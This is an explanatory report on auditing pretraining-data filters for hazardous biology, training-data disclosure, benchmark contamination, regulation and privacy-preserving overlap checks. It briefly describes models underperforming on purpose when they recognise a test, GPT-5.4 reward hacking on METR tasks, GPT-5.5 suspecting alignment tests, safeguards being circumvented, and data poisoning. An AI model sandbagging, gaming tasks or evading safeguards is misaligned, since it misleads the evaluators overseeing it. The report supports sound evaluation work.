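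In the example, hazardous documents make up 0.0005% of the corpus after filtering, assuming that they are as long as harmless ones. To show that the share is no higher than that, the auditor would have to read about 600,000 documents without finding a hazardous one. At one minute per document, this would take a single reader more than five years. The audit would probably fail anyway, because a sample of 600,000 documents from a corpus with exactly that share would contain three hazardous ones on average.

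Sampling where hazards are most likely would help. Suppose the keywords miss 2% of the hazardous tokens, or 20 million, and the classifier wrongly approves another 30 million. If the documents that the keywords flagged and the classifier approved make up 5% of the data, the hazardous share among them is 0.006%, and a clean sample of 50,000 would be enough to bound it. But this sample would not include the 20 million tokens that the keywords missed. An auditor would need another method to find those, such as searching for the same topics in other languages.

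Testing the filter itself takes much less work. The auditor could run it on 400 documents that experts have labelled as hazardous. If it catches 380 of them, the catch rate is 95%, give or take about 2 points. This works only if the labelled documents resemble the hazardous ones in the corpus, which is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents that an AI model had written. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed documents and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). When they used it as a second check on documents that another classifier had flagged, the filtering no longer lowered the model's WMDP score but raised it slightly. They suspect that real web documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

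### Why a low score is not enough

Few outsiders can inspect a filter, and a low score on a hazard test is not enough to confirm that hazardous data was removed. The model may lack the knowledge, but it may also refuse to answer, or do badly on purpose because it recognises a test. Or the developer may have removed only the material that the test covers. The table shows the pattern an evaluator could expect in each case.

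| Reason for the low score | After fine-tuning on unrelated text | After fine-tuning on hazardous text | On new questions about the same hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Stays low | Rises slowly | Low |
| The model refuses | Often rises | Rises quickly | Low |
| The model does badly on purpose | May rise | Probably rises quickly | Low if it recognises a test |
| The developer removed only what the test covers | Stays low | Rises slowly | Higher |

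The first row matches what O'Brien and colleagues measured. The row on deliberate underperformance is the least certain, because such a model's response to fine-tuning would depend on how it came to underperform.

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can avoid refusals more simply by using the completion test, in which the model never writes an answer and so can't decline. Evaluators who see only text can't do this, and most released models have had refusal training. Filtering can also make a model with this training refuse more often. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to decline medical questions, and the one trained without medical tokens declined twice as often as the unfiltered one. Because refusal training and filtering can both raise the refusal rate, a high rate is weak evidence about the training data.

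Even in the best research, the filter can fit the test too closely. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from the papers that WMDP's designers had used to write the biology questions, and they used the same papers for the fine-tuning attack. Removing the sources of the questions should lower the WMDP score, so the drop is weaker evidence about hazards that the designers left out. The filter in this study was at least very broad, but a developer that keeps its filter secret could get a similar drop by deleting far less.

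An average can also obscure large differences between viruses. In the protein study, removing viral proteins lowered the correlation between the largest model's predictions of viral mutation effects and the actual effects by 0.124 on average. The drop was 0.342 for the virus family that includes HIV but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on influenza.

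OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* describes how the company fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might. OpenAI concluded that the model still did not reach "High", a capability level in its safety framework, in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack. This is useful evidence about the risk of releasing the model, but weak evidence that the filter worked, because an unfiltered version might have fallen short too. The cyberattack result also suggests this, since the model fell short there even though OpenAI's description of the filter emphasises biology.

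### What would support a filtering claim

The developer would first have to say what it counts as hazardous. Maiwald and colleagues used nested definitions, ranging from all viral proteins and their close relatives to influenza A alone. For models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as one limited to viruses that infect humans, but its effect on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. A developer that used either filter could say it had removed dangerous viral proteins. For text, the developer could define hazardous content with a list of topics and examples of borderline documents, though it might have to show the most sensitive examples to selected evaluators only.

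The developer should then report how much it removed and how often the filter was wrong, measured on real documents not used to build the filter. It should give separate rates for each language and medium, as Charnock and colleagues propose. The *Deep Ignorance* keywords, for instance, are English and would catch few hazardous documents in Russian or Chinese. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on text alone, so it would not need to report a separate rate for images.

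Synthetic data needs a separate check because an older, unfiltered model used to generate it can pass on hazardous knowledge, just as it can pass on memorized test questions. Even false information can raise scores on hazardous questions, as often happened when O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology in the hope of making their models more ignorant. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

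The claim also has to cover later stages of training. OpenAI's statement on gpt-oss concerns pretraining. The recovery experiments show that fine-tuning on a modest number of biology papers could undo much of a pretraining filter's effect. Reinforcement learning on laboratory problems could also teach some of the same skills without using any documents that a filter would remove.

Behavioural tests would complete the evidence for the claim, ideally by comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model that are otherwise identical. Without the unfiltered model, nobody can tell how much the filter lowered the score. Training a leading model twice would be far too expensive, but developers could train smaller pairs, as Anthropic did, and show how the effect changes with size. They could then fine-tune the released model on both harmless and hazardous text and report how much of each it took to raise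 the score. O'Brien and colleagues ran all their pretraining under a $476,000 computing contract, which a large developer could easily afford.

### What filtering may cost

The main objection to filtering is that it also removes useful knowledge. Because hazardous text is rare, even an accurate filter deletes mostly harmless text. In the example with 10 trillion tokens, a filter that wrongly removes 1% of harmless text would delete about 100 billion harmless tokens along with 950 million hazardous ones.

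The measured losses are smaller than this suggests. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model whose filter used the classifier only in the annealing stage lost 0.1 points on MMLU, with the deleted documents replaced by biology papers that the classifier had approved. Chen and colleagues found that performance in chemistry and general biology fell first when they filtered too aggressively, and Rathi and Radford saw a slight drop in biology after removing medicine. But these are mostly multiple-choice tests at school or university level. They would not show whether a model had become less useful to vaccine researchers, for whom the harm would be greatest. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

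Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version with the missing material trained back in. It would then be an advantage that lost capabilities are easy to restore, though this is a weakness when an attacker has the model's parameters. The two models would have different capabilities and might share a name, so evaluators would have to report which one they tested.

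### Models that can look things up

Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with an AI model's help and tested their models on each question with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstract, so it complements filtering. None of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

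A model with a search tool could find such passages. The researchers reply that a person could run the same search, so the model adds little danger when the answer is easy to find. This is convincing for isolated facts, but less so for a model that can find twenty papers, understand them and adapt a procedure to the user's equipment, which a novice with a search engine could not do. Rathi and Radford make a better argument for filtering in this situation, which is that a model lacking background knowledge has to do more of its reasoning in writing, giving the developer's monitoring systems more text in which to notice a dangerous request. That helps only while the developer runs the model, because nobody monitors downloaded copies.

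O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. To check a filtering claim, an evaluator should test the model without search, because search results would hide any gap in its knowledge. To find out how dangerous the model is in use, the evaluator must test it again with the tools its users will have.

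## How much do developers disclose about training data, and what must they disclose?

Developers can answer most of an evaluator's questions about training data, but how much they disclose depends on who is asking. Anyone can read their system cards and technical reports. An evaluator who tests a model by agreement with the developer may also get confidential information, which the evaluator's report may or may not mention. Laws now also require developers to disclose some information to the public and regulators.

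### What developers published about overlap in 2024

The study by Zhang and colleagues covers 30 developers' flagship models, using results published before September 2024. A developer passed if it had released its training data, or if it had published figures for the overlap between its training data and its tests and explained how it got them. A developer that had removed test material in advance could count its overlap as zero. Zhang and colleagues did not assess the quality of developers' methods.

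Six developers passed before Zhang and colleagues contacted the rest. Alibaba, Apple and Writer then supplied what was missing, bringing the total to nine. Since a request was enough for these three, some developers may stay silent because nobody has asked, rather than to keep the figures secret. But 21 developers still failed. Google had published too little about its method, and the study found no analysis from the other 20, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

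Four of the nine developers (EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, Together AI and the BigCode project) had released their training data, so anyone can search it for any test. The other five kept their data private and published an analysis.

| Model | Tests covered | How the developer looked for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6 of 8 | Three random 50-character samples from each test item |
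| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 15 | Matching runs of eight tokens, with a separate threshold for each test |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | 8 of 14 | Matching runs of 13 tokens |
| Palmyra X V3 (Writer) | 27 | A script that Zhang and colleagues supplied |
| Apple Intelligence (Apple) | 12 of 24 | Removal of documents that shared runs of 4 to 13 tokens with a test |

These methods differ so much that readers can't compare the results. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the test items and the training data, so a stray line break could not prevent a match. But it then checked only three random 50-character samples from each item. If an item has 500 characters and a web page quotes the first 250, each sample has about a 45% chance of falling wholly within the quoted half, so all three miss it in about one case in six.

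Apple exempted phrases that occurred at least 1,000 times, treating them as common usage. This spares a lot of harmless text, but it could also spare a famous test question that appears on enough websites.

A single percentage can also combine different kinds of overlap. Zhang and colleagues compared tests with The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that some matches were leaked questions from MMLU and MATH. Others were news quotations or stock phrases, such as the opening of a typical question from the American law school admission test. Writer found overlap in 13 of its 27 tests, but a reader can't tell how many matches would have helped the model without seeing the matching text.

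The tests that Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple checked cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and similar subjects, and none is a dangerous capability test. Someone assessing whether these models could help with a biological weapon would therefore have learned little even from the developers that passed.

### The 2025 transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for a particular disclosure. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024.

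The two averages are not directly comparable. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers made several of the others stricter. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". The researchers also added four companies that scored low: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged about 49 in 2025, so the added companies account for a good part of the drop.

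Some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information, such as how much computing power AI21 Labs used for training. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned the delay.

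Companies also cooperated less. The summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to prepare their own reports, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined argued that this kind of transparency does not suit businesses that sell to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

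Training data is among the topics companies disclose least about. The index has 12 indicators on how a company acquired its data, such as its largest sources of licensed and synthetic data. Five more cover the data's size, language mix, subject mix, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it.

| Company and model | Points for data acquisition (of 12) | Points for data properties (of 5) |
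|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 7 | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0 | 0 |

The companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing data properties. IBM earned half of all the points awarded, and the average without it is about 8%. At most two companies disclosed the mix of subjects in their data, the property an evaluator would most like to know. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned only one point, for disclosing the size of their data.

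A company can earn a point without making the information public. Wan and colleagues generally awarded the point if a contract prevented the company from disclosing something and the company said so clearly. For data sources, they asked only for the five largest of each kind. This is a reasonable way to learn what a corpus mostly consists of, but it can't reveal a leaked test because tests are so small. A benchmark of 500 questions with 120 tokens each has 60,000 tokens, or 0.0000006% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

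The index therefore has a separate indicator for train-test overlap, and none of the 13 companies earned that point, although 12 of them had published capability test results. Even IBM, which earned every point on how it built its model, did not adequately report overlap.

Older models from four of the 13 (Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) had passed in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. This shows that an evaluator can't assume that a developer with an analysis of one model will have one for the next. It does not prove that the four became more secretive, because the two studies applied different standards. The index leaves out non-profit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI, which are the most likely to do well on this indicator.

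Companies disclosed somewhat more about post-training. Seven listed the capabilities they had deliberately trained for at that stage. The others tended to list their models' strengths without making clear whether they had trained for them. Even a list of trained capabilities would not show how closely the training tasks resembled a given test.

### What system cards contain

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.5 list similar broad kinds of sources. Only Anthropic's card mentions data generated by the developer and gives a cutoff date for web pages. The cutoff date is probably the most useful fact in either description. Neither card gives the size of the training corpus or the share from each source.

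The Opus 4.5 card gives much more detail about how Anthropic searched for test material than about the data it searched. It came out after Wan and colleagues had collected and scored the evidence on Claude 4, an earlier generation, so it did not count toward Anthropic's score in the index. The card probably would not have earned the overlap point anyway, because it gives no overlap figures.

A broader audit of reporting, by Angulo and colleagues in 2026, began with 41 documents: 21 from seven organizations and 20 papers on evaluation. Two outside coders read them, and the final results cover 38. For each document, the coders took the first capability score in the main text and checked whether the document addressed each of the five kinds of contamination. They counted a statement as full only if it contained the required details, and counted a passing reference only as a mention.

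| Kind of contamination | Full statement | Any mention | Coders gave the same rating | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 of 38 | 8 of 38 | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 3 of 38 | 6 of 38 | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 3 of 38 | 4 of 38 | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 1 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 55% | 0.24 |

The last row covers only the 21 documents on tests where the model could have obtained an answer during the run. System cards disclosed the least, which Angulo and colleagues attribute to their format, since each card covers dozens of tests in limited space. The audit measures typical practice and can miss the best practice, because it uses only the first score and may not count a careful discussion of a later test.

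The last column needs some explanation, because it seems to contradict the one before it. The statistic κ (kappa) compares the coders' actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose one coder finds nothing about derivative contamination in any of 29 documents, while the other finds nothing in 23 and something in six. They agree on 23 of 29, or 79%. The agreement expected by chance is also 79%, because the first coder always answers "nothing" and the second does so 79% of the time, so κ is zero. A low κ can therefore mean that such information is rare, not that the coders read badly. Angulo and colleagues explain the results for derivative, temporal and distributional contamination this way.

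Rarity does not explain the coders' weak agreement on acquired contamination. They often disagreed about whether the category applied. One of the paper's authors settled the disputed ratings. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, and Angulo and colleagues do not present them as a census of the field, because so many of the documents come from seven organizations. Even so, 30 of the 38 documents contained nothing on direct contamination, the best known of the five kinds. The coders would have to have made very large errors for reporting on it to be good.

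By comparison, the scorers of the transparency index gave the same rating in 89.4% of cases. They belonged to the team that wrote the indicators, whereas the people who scored the audit had to learn the rules from a manual. Comparing developers' disclosures on contamination will require clearer rules than the audit had.

### What developers tell the evaluators they work with

METR's reports give some idea of what developers tell evaluators privately. Neither OpenAI's published assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nor METR's list of the materials it received for GPT-5.6 Sol covers whether METR's tasks were in the training data. But the questionnaire that OpenAI answered for GPT-5.6 Sol may have covered contamination, and OpenAI may have shared information that METR could not publish.

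OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators lists the support it gives them. OpenAI shares advice on getting the best performance out of its models and asks evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its coding agent. It also provides reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) where evaluators need them to look for deception or deliberate underperformance. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, have used such traces since GPT-5. The list of support does not mention training data, overlap figures or decontamination results.

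Yet the same playbook lists contamination as a threat to test validity. It asks evaluators to report how they looked for contamination and how any confirmed cases affected the score. It also recommends using private or new tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Evaluators can run this check without the developer's help, but it mainly catches models that recite those details.

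In an example from the playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. Removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. METR could make this correction because it had records of what the model did on each task. To correct for contamination in the same way, it would need to know which tasks the model had trained on, and usually only the developer can find that out.

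Reasoning traces can partly make up for this, as they did in the SWE-bench Verified audit. They can also show that a model suspects it is being tested. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model answered correctly even when it had a reason to underperform, but in 52% of those samples its traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. The final answers alone would not have revealed this. Traces are less reliable for detecting memorized answers, because a model can use one without mentioning its source.

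The playbook also discusses tests of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI gave the institute a set of malicious cyber requests, and the institute's experts found a way around the model's safeguards that worked on all of them. OpenAI's account describes the attack method and the software the testers built, but not what they learned about the training data. This omission matters little for a test of safeguards, which checks whether the model will comply. But to interpret the institute's tests of how far a model can get in a simulated network, a reader would want to know whether the training data included published solutions to similar exercises.

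The transparency index is a rough check on other companies. Five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Only IBM, and possibly Writer, earned the point for disclosing that a third party had direct access to the training data. A company could have given an evaluator this access confidentially, but then readers of the evaluator's report would not know that anyone had checked the data.

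Angulo and colleagues propose a form that would make this silence easier to interpret. For each kind of contamination, whoever reports a score would enter "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Anyone who enters "unknown" should say whether nobody in their position could find out, they did not check, or the information is confidential. If evaluators filled in the form, readers could distinguish a developer that refused to answer from an evaluator that never asked. The entries are self-reported, so they could still be false.

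### Why developers keep training data secret

Copyright is the most immediate reason developers withhold information about their training data. Wan and colleagues note that current lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A second reason is competition, because the choice and mixture of data help make one model better than another. A third is poisoning, because someone who knows which websites a developer collects can plant text there to influence the next model. All three are good reasons not to publish a full list of sources, but they are weaker reasons to withhold the number of test items found in the data, which would help a competitor or attacker very little. Copyright is a partial exception, because if most questions from a test based on one textbook turned up in the data, the textbook's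 publisher could use that number as evidence. These pressures also affect some companies more than others. IBM has shown that a company can disclose a great deal, but it may have less to lose than the developers of the most capable models.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used for training. The rule has applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The European Commission can enforce the rule from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

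The Commission's template for the summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. The developer names the large public datasets it used and states whether it used licensed data, user data or synthetic data. It also lists the web domains from which it took the most content, which for a large company means the top 10%. It reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two corpora in it could differ in size by a factor of several thousand.

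The list would help an evaluator most with derivative contamination. If a biology test draws on articles from a particular journal and the journal's website is on the list, the model's training data may well include the articles behind the questions. If the site is missing, the evaluator can conclude little, because the developer may have licensed the articles or collected them from a smaller site outside the top 10%. The list is nearly useless for detecting direct contamination. GitHub, for example, hosts ordinary code as well as test files, so its presence on the list would not show whether the developer had kept the files of any particular test in the training data.

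The template also covers the removal of illegal content, but most hazardous biology is legal to publish and often appears in respectable journals. A developer could therefore complete the summary without saying whether it had filtered out papers on dangerous viruses.

Regulators can obtain more than the public. Under the Act, a developer must keep technical documentation that includes the type and origin of its training data and how it selected and cleaned the data. It must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation could reveal that a filter existed and roughly how it worked, but the developer has no general duty to give it to external evaluators.

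Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories agree to give their evaluation teams information that includes relevant training data and test sets, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method of evaluation. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to addressing evaluators' questions. An evaluator could argue that an overlap count is appropriate because nobody can interpret a score on a published biology test without one. A developer could reply that a written assurance is enough, or that a private test makes the information unnecessary.

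It is too early to judge how the Code has affected disclosure of training data. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the index than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The researchers also collected their evidence in 2025, before companies had much time to change their practices.

### California's rules

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, it requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post summaries of their training datasets on their websites, including the sources and types of data. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data, and whether they cleaned or modified the datasets and why. They may give the number of data points as a general range.

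A developer could use the entry on cleaning to describe its decontamination or its filtering of hazardous material, which would help an evaluator. But an entry for the same corpus could still be accurate if it mentioned only the removal of duplicates and low-quality text to improve performance, which would not help an evaluator.

At the end of 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that even these general descriptions would force it to reveal trade secrets. The company had scored no points for data acquisition or data properties on the transparency index. A count of the overlap between its training data and a single test would reveal much less about xAI's sources than the descriptions would, though a high count could be more embarrassing.

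California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act addresses severe risks more directly. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require them to describe the training data or report any overlap between that data and the tests used in the assessments.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Were the test's items in the data? | What did the model practise? | Did the developer filter out hazards? |
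|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | No answer | Broad sources only | Illegal content only |
| EU technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Not specifically | Partly | Partly |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation teams | Possibly, if "appropriate" | Possibly, if "appropriate" | Possibly, if "appropriate" |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | No answer | Broad sources and types only | Only if the developer mentions it |

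## How could evaluators get answers without being handed the data?

None of the EU or Californian rules clearly entitles an external evaluator to know how many of its test questions are in a model's training data. The evaluator can't search the data, because the developer won't hand it over. The developer could run the search, but an evaluator with a private test has good reason not to send the questions, since they could end up in the next model's training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret.

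Both sides also have legal or safety reasons for secrecy. A corpus may include data from users of the developer's other services, which privacy law may prevent the developer from sharing. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks can themselves be hazardous. The questions also reveal what the evaluator measures, which a developer could use to game the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen cars that detected the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering-wheel position and behaved differently during it.

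An evaluator can't verify a developer's promise not to store the test questions, so the creators of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on "semi-private" questions and held back a fully private set. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for secure audits protect the developer's secrets but neglect the evaluator's.

### Three levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of information about training data that a developer could give an evaluator.

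| Level | What the developer discloses | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Excluded topics and sources, dual-use topics included, subjects covered in fine-tuning | Which dangerous skills should we test? |
| Substantial | Share of dual-use data, estimates of how much passed the filters, breakdown by language and medium | How well did the filtering work? |
| Comprehensive | Full composition, methods of selecting data and generating synthetic data, controlled queries | What did the model practise, and is a particular text in the data? |

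The composition of the training data matters when a result looks like general skill. In 2023, researchers presented GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, as a sign of its abilities. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar ones. Programmers had posted TikZ animals online.

The scheme leaves out much of what an evaluator needs to judge contamination. No level includes the number of test items in the data, the number of copies, or when in training the model saw them. The levels also omit the data's cutoff date, which an evaluator needs to rule out temporal contamination. Controlled queries could fill some of these gaps, but Charnock and colleagues leave them out of their three packages of access. Their middle package requires no more information about training data than the lowest, so a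 developer could provide it in full without estimating how much hazardous material its filter missed. Charnock and colleagues also report that no leading company appears to have disclosed more than the minimal level.

A leaked test is too small to show up in composition figures, so someone has to search for it. The table compares six ways to search.

| Method | Does the developer see the test questions? | Does the evaluator see the data? | Can it find reworded copies? |
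|---|---|---|---|
| Query service | Yes | Only match counts | Some, with a suitable index |
| Corpus fingerprint | No | No, but it can test guesses | No |
| Private set intersection | No | No | No |
| Secure enclave | No | No | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Signed statement | Usually | No | Depends on the developer's search |

### A service that returns match counts

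The developer could build a searchable index of its corpus. The evaluator would submit a piece of text and get back the number of documents that contain it. This would supply the overlap figure and the number of copies. It would work better for tests than for hazardous material, because the evaluator has to know what text to look for.

Tools for searching training data already exist. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a programming model whose developers published a search tool for its whole training set, and OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute's tool for finding the sources of a model's responses, searches several trillion tokens. An index takes up more space than the text. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) gives the example of a 1.54-terabyte corpus with a 2.78-terabyte index. At that ratio, a 50-terabyte corpus would need an index of about 90 terabytes, which a large developer could easily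 afford.

The greater risk for the developer is that someone could use the counts to reconstruct documents. An attacker could submit a phrase, try different next words until one returned a match, and repeat. The service could limit the number of queries or make the counts less precise. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot, unrelated to AI, of a comparable service that adds random noise to counts and hides any result below five.

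That cutoff would hide too much in a search for test questions, because Bordt and colleagues found that even four copies of a question can raise a small model's accuracy. A better compromise would be to report one total for the whole test, such as 140 of 500 questions found. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to search the right corpus, report the true count and not keep the questions.

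### A fingerprint of the corpus

The evaluator can keep its questions secret if the developer gives it something it can search on its own computer. Marone and Van Durme propose a compact record that contains none of the corpus's text. The record is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0.

To record a piece of text, the developer puts it through several hash functions. Each one converts the text into a position in the row of bits, and the developer sets the bit at that position to 1. To look up a piece of text, the evaluator calculates its positions with the same functions. If any of those bits is 0, the developer never recorded that text. If all are 1, the text is probably in the corpus, although other texts may have set the same bits.

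With m bits, n recorded pieces and k hash functions, the share of absent pieces that wrongly appear present is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per piece and seven hash functions, a Bloom filter's false positive rate is (1 − e^(−0.7))⁷, or about 0.8%. A trillion pieces would need 10 trillion bits, or 1.25 terabytes. If each piece has 50 characters and the pieces don't overlap, they would cover 50 trillion characters, or very roughly 10 trillion tokens.

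An error rate of 0.8% is too high if the evaluator relies on single matches. A question of 120 tokens contains 101 runs of 20 tokens, so a question that is not in the corpus has about a 56% chance of at least one false match. In a real copy, the recorded pieces follow one another without gaps, so the evaluator can require two matches exactly 20 tokens apart. This lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5%.

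Marone and Van Durme recorded the Pile, a public corpus of about 890 gigabytes, in a 27-gigabyte filter. They used 14 bits per piece of text, which reduced false matches to about 0.1%. Building the filter took around 12 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores. They checked 136,000 items from three test sets in 16.5 seconds. In a separate search of translation tests, they found a complete document from a 2020 English-Inuktitut test.

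The filter can't find paraphrases because hash functions are designed to give unrelated positions for even slightly different texts. If the corpus has "the virus attaches to the cell" and a test question has "the virus binds to the cell," every piece containing the changed words gets new positions. The filter also stores no meanings or readable text to search for similar content, so it would miss translations and other semantic duplicates.

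The filter can miss short exact copies too. Because the recorded pieces don't overlap, a copied sentence may straddle two of them without containing either in full. With 50-character pieces, a copy must be at least 99 characters long to guarantee that it contains a whole piece. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), which used such a filter to check whether programming examples were in a training corpus, notes that this storage method also undercounts duplicates. The filter gives only a yes or no for each piece, so the evaluator can't tell how many copies of a question there are or whether the answer was next to it.

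Whoever holds the filter can test as many guesses as they like, which is a drawback for the developer. Reconstructing an unknown document would be hard, because the holder would have to guess 50 characters at a time, but a publisher could easily check whether its own book was in the data. Marone and Van Durme suggest that even developers with secret corpora could publish such filters, but the copyright risk makes that unlikely. Sharing one with a few evaluators under contract is more realistic.

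### Comparing two secret lists

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the items that two lists have in common without revealing the rest. One version would work as follows for a corpus and a test:

1. The developer converts each piece of text x in its corpus into a number H(x), raises it to a secret power b, and gives the evaluator the results, perhaps as a Bloom filter.
2. The evaluator does the same with each piece y of its test, using its own secret power a, and sends H(y)^a to the developer.
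3. The developer raises each number to the power b and returns H(y)^(ab).
4. The evaluator removes its own power a, which leaves H(y)^b, and checks whether that number is among the developer's results.

The calculations use arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out a secret exponent from the results. The developer sees only random-looking numbers and learns how many pieces the evaluator checked, but not what they contain. The evaluator needs the developer's help to test new guesses, so the developer can limit their number, which removes the main drawback of the fingerprint.

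The evaluator could also mix in control passages that the model almost certainly trained on, such as old Wikipedia articles. If these don't match, the developer's list or its replies are wrong. The developer can't tell the control passages from the test questions, so it can't give false replies about the test alone. It could still leave a known public benchmark out of its list before the procedure starts.

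Web browsers use similar methods to check passwords against lists of billions of leaked ones. Preparing a list of a trillion pieces of text would be a much larger job, taking about 28,000 core-hours if one processor core can raise 10,000 numbers to a power each second. That is little computing for a company that trains large models, but the method would still find only exact matches.

### Searching inside a secure enclave

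A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that uses encryption to keep data hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a search program. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it has loaded, and each side checks this before sending its encrypted data. The enclave decrypts the corpus and the test, compares them, and releases only the agreed result.

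Because the program works on readable text, it can compare meanings as well as words. It could run the kind of embedding search that Spiesberger and colleagues used to find semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and an AI judge inside the enclave could review the closest matches. Of the methods that keep both sides' material secret, only this one could give a good count of reworded questions.

Trials so far have tested models rather than searched training data. In 2024, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for private data analysis, ran the small pilot described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset, both already public, so neither side had a secret to protect. OpenMined's later announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,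 reports a trial with confidential material. That is progress, but a training corpus is far larger than a benchmark and would have to pass through the enclave in pieces. Charnock and colleagues also note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient for large computations.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks this way, acknowledges that users must trust the company that makes the processor. Researchers have also broken some enclaves, for example by giving the processor false information about its memory. Such attacks are easier for someone with physical access to the machine, so a neutral data centre would be a better location than the developer's own.

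### Is it the corpus the model trained on?

Any of these searches could give a correct answer about the supplied data even if the model was trained on different data. A developer could leave out a dataset by mistake or deliberately supply a cleaned copy. An enclave's attestation identifies the program that ran, but does not show that the developer trained the model on the supplied data.

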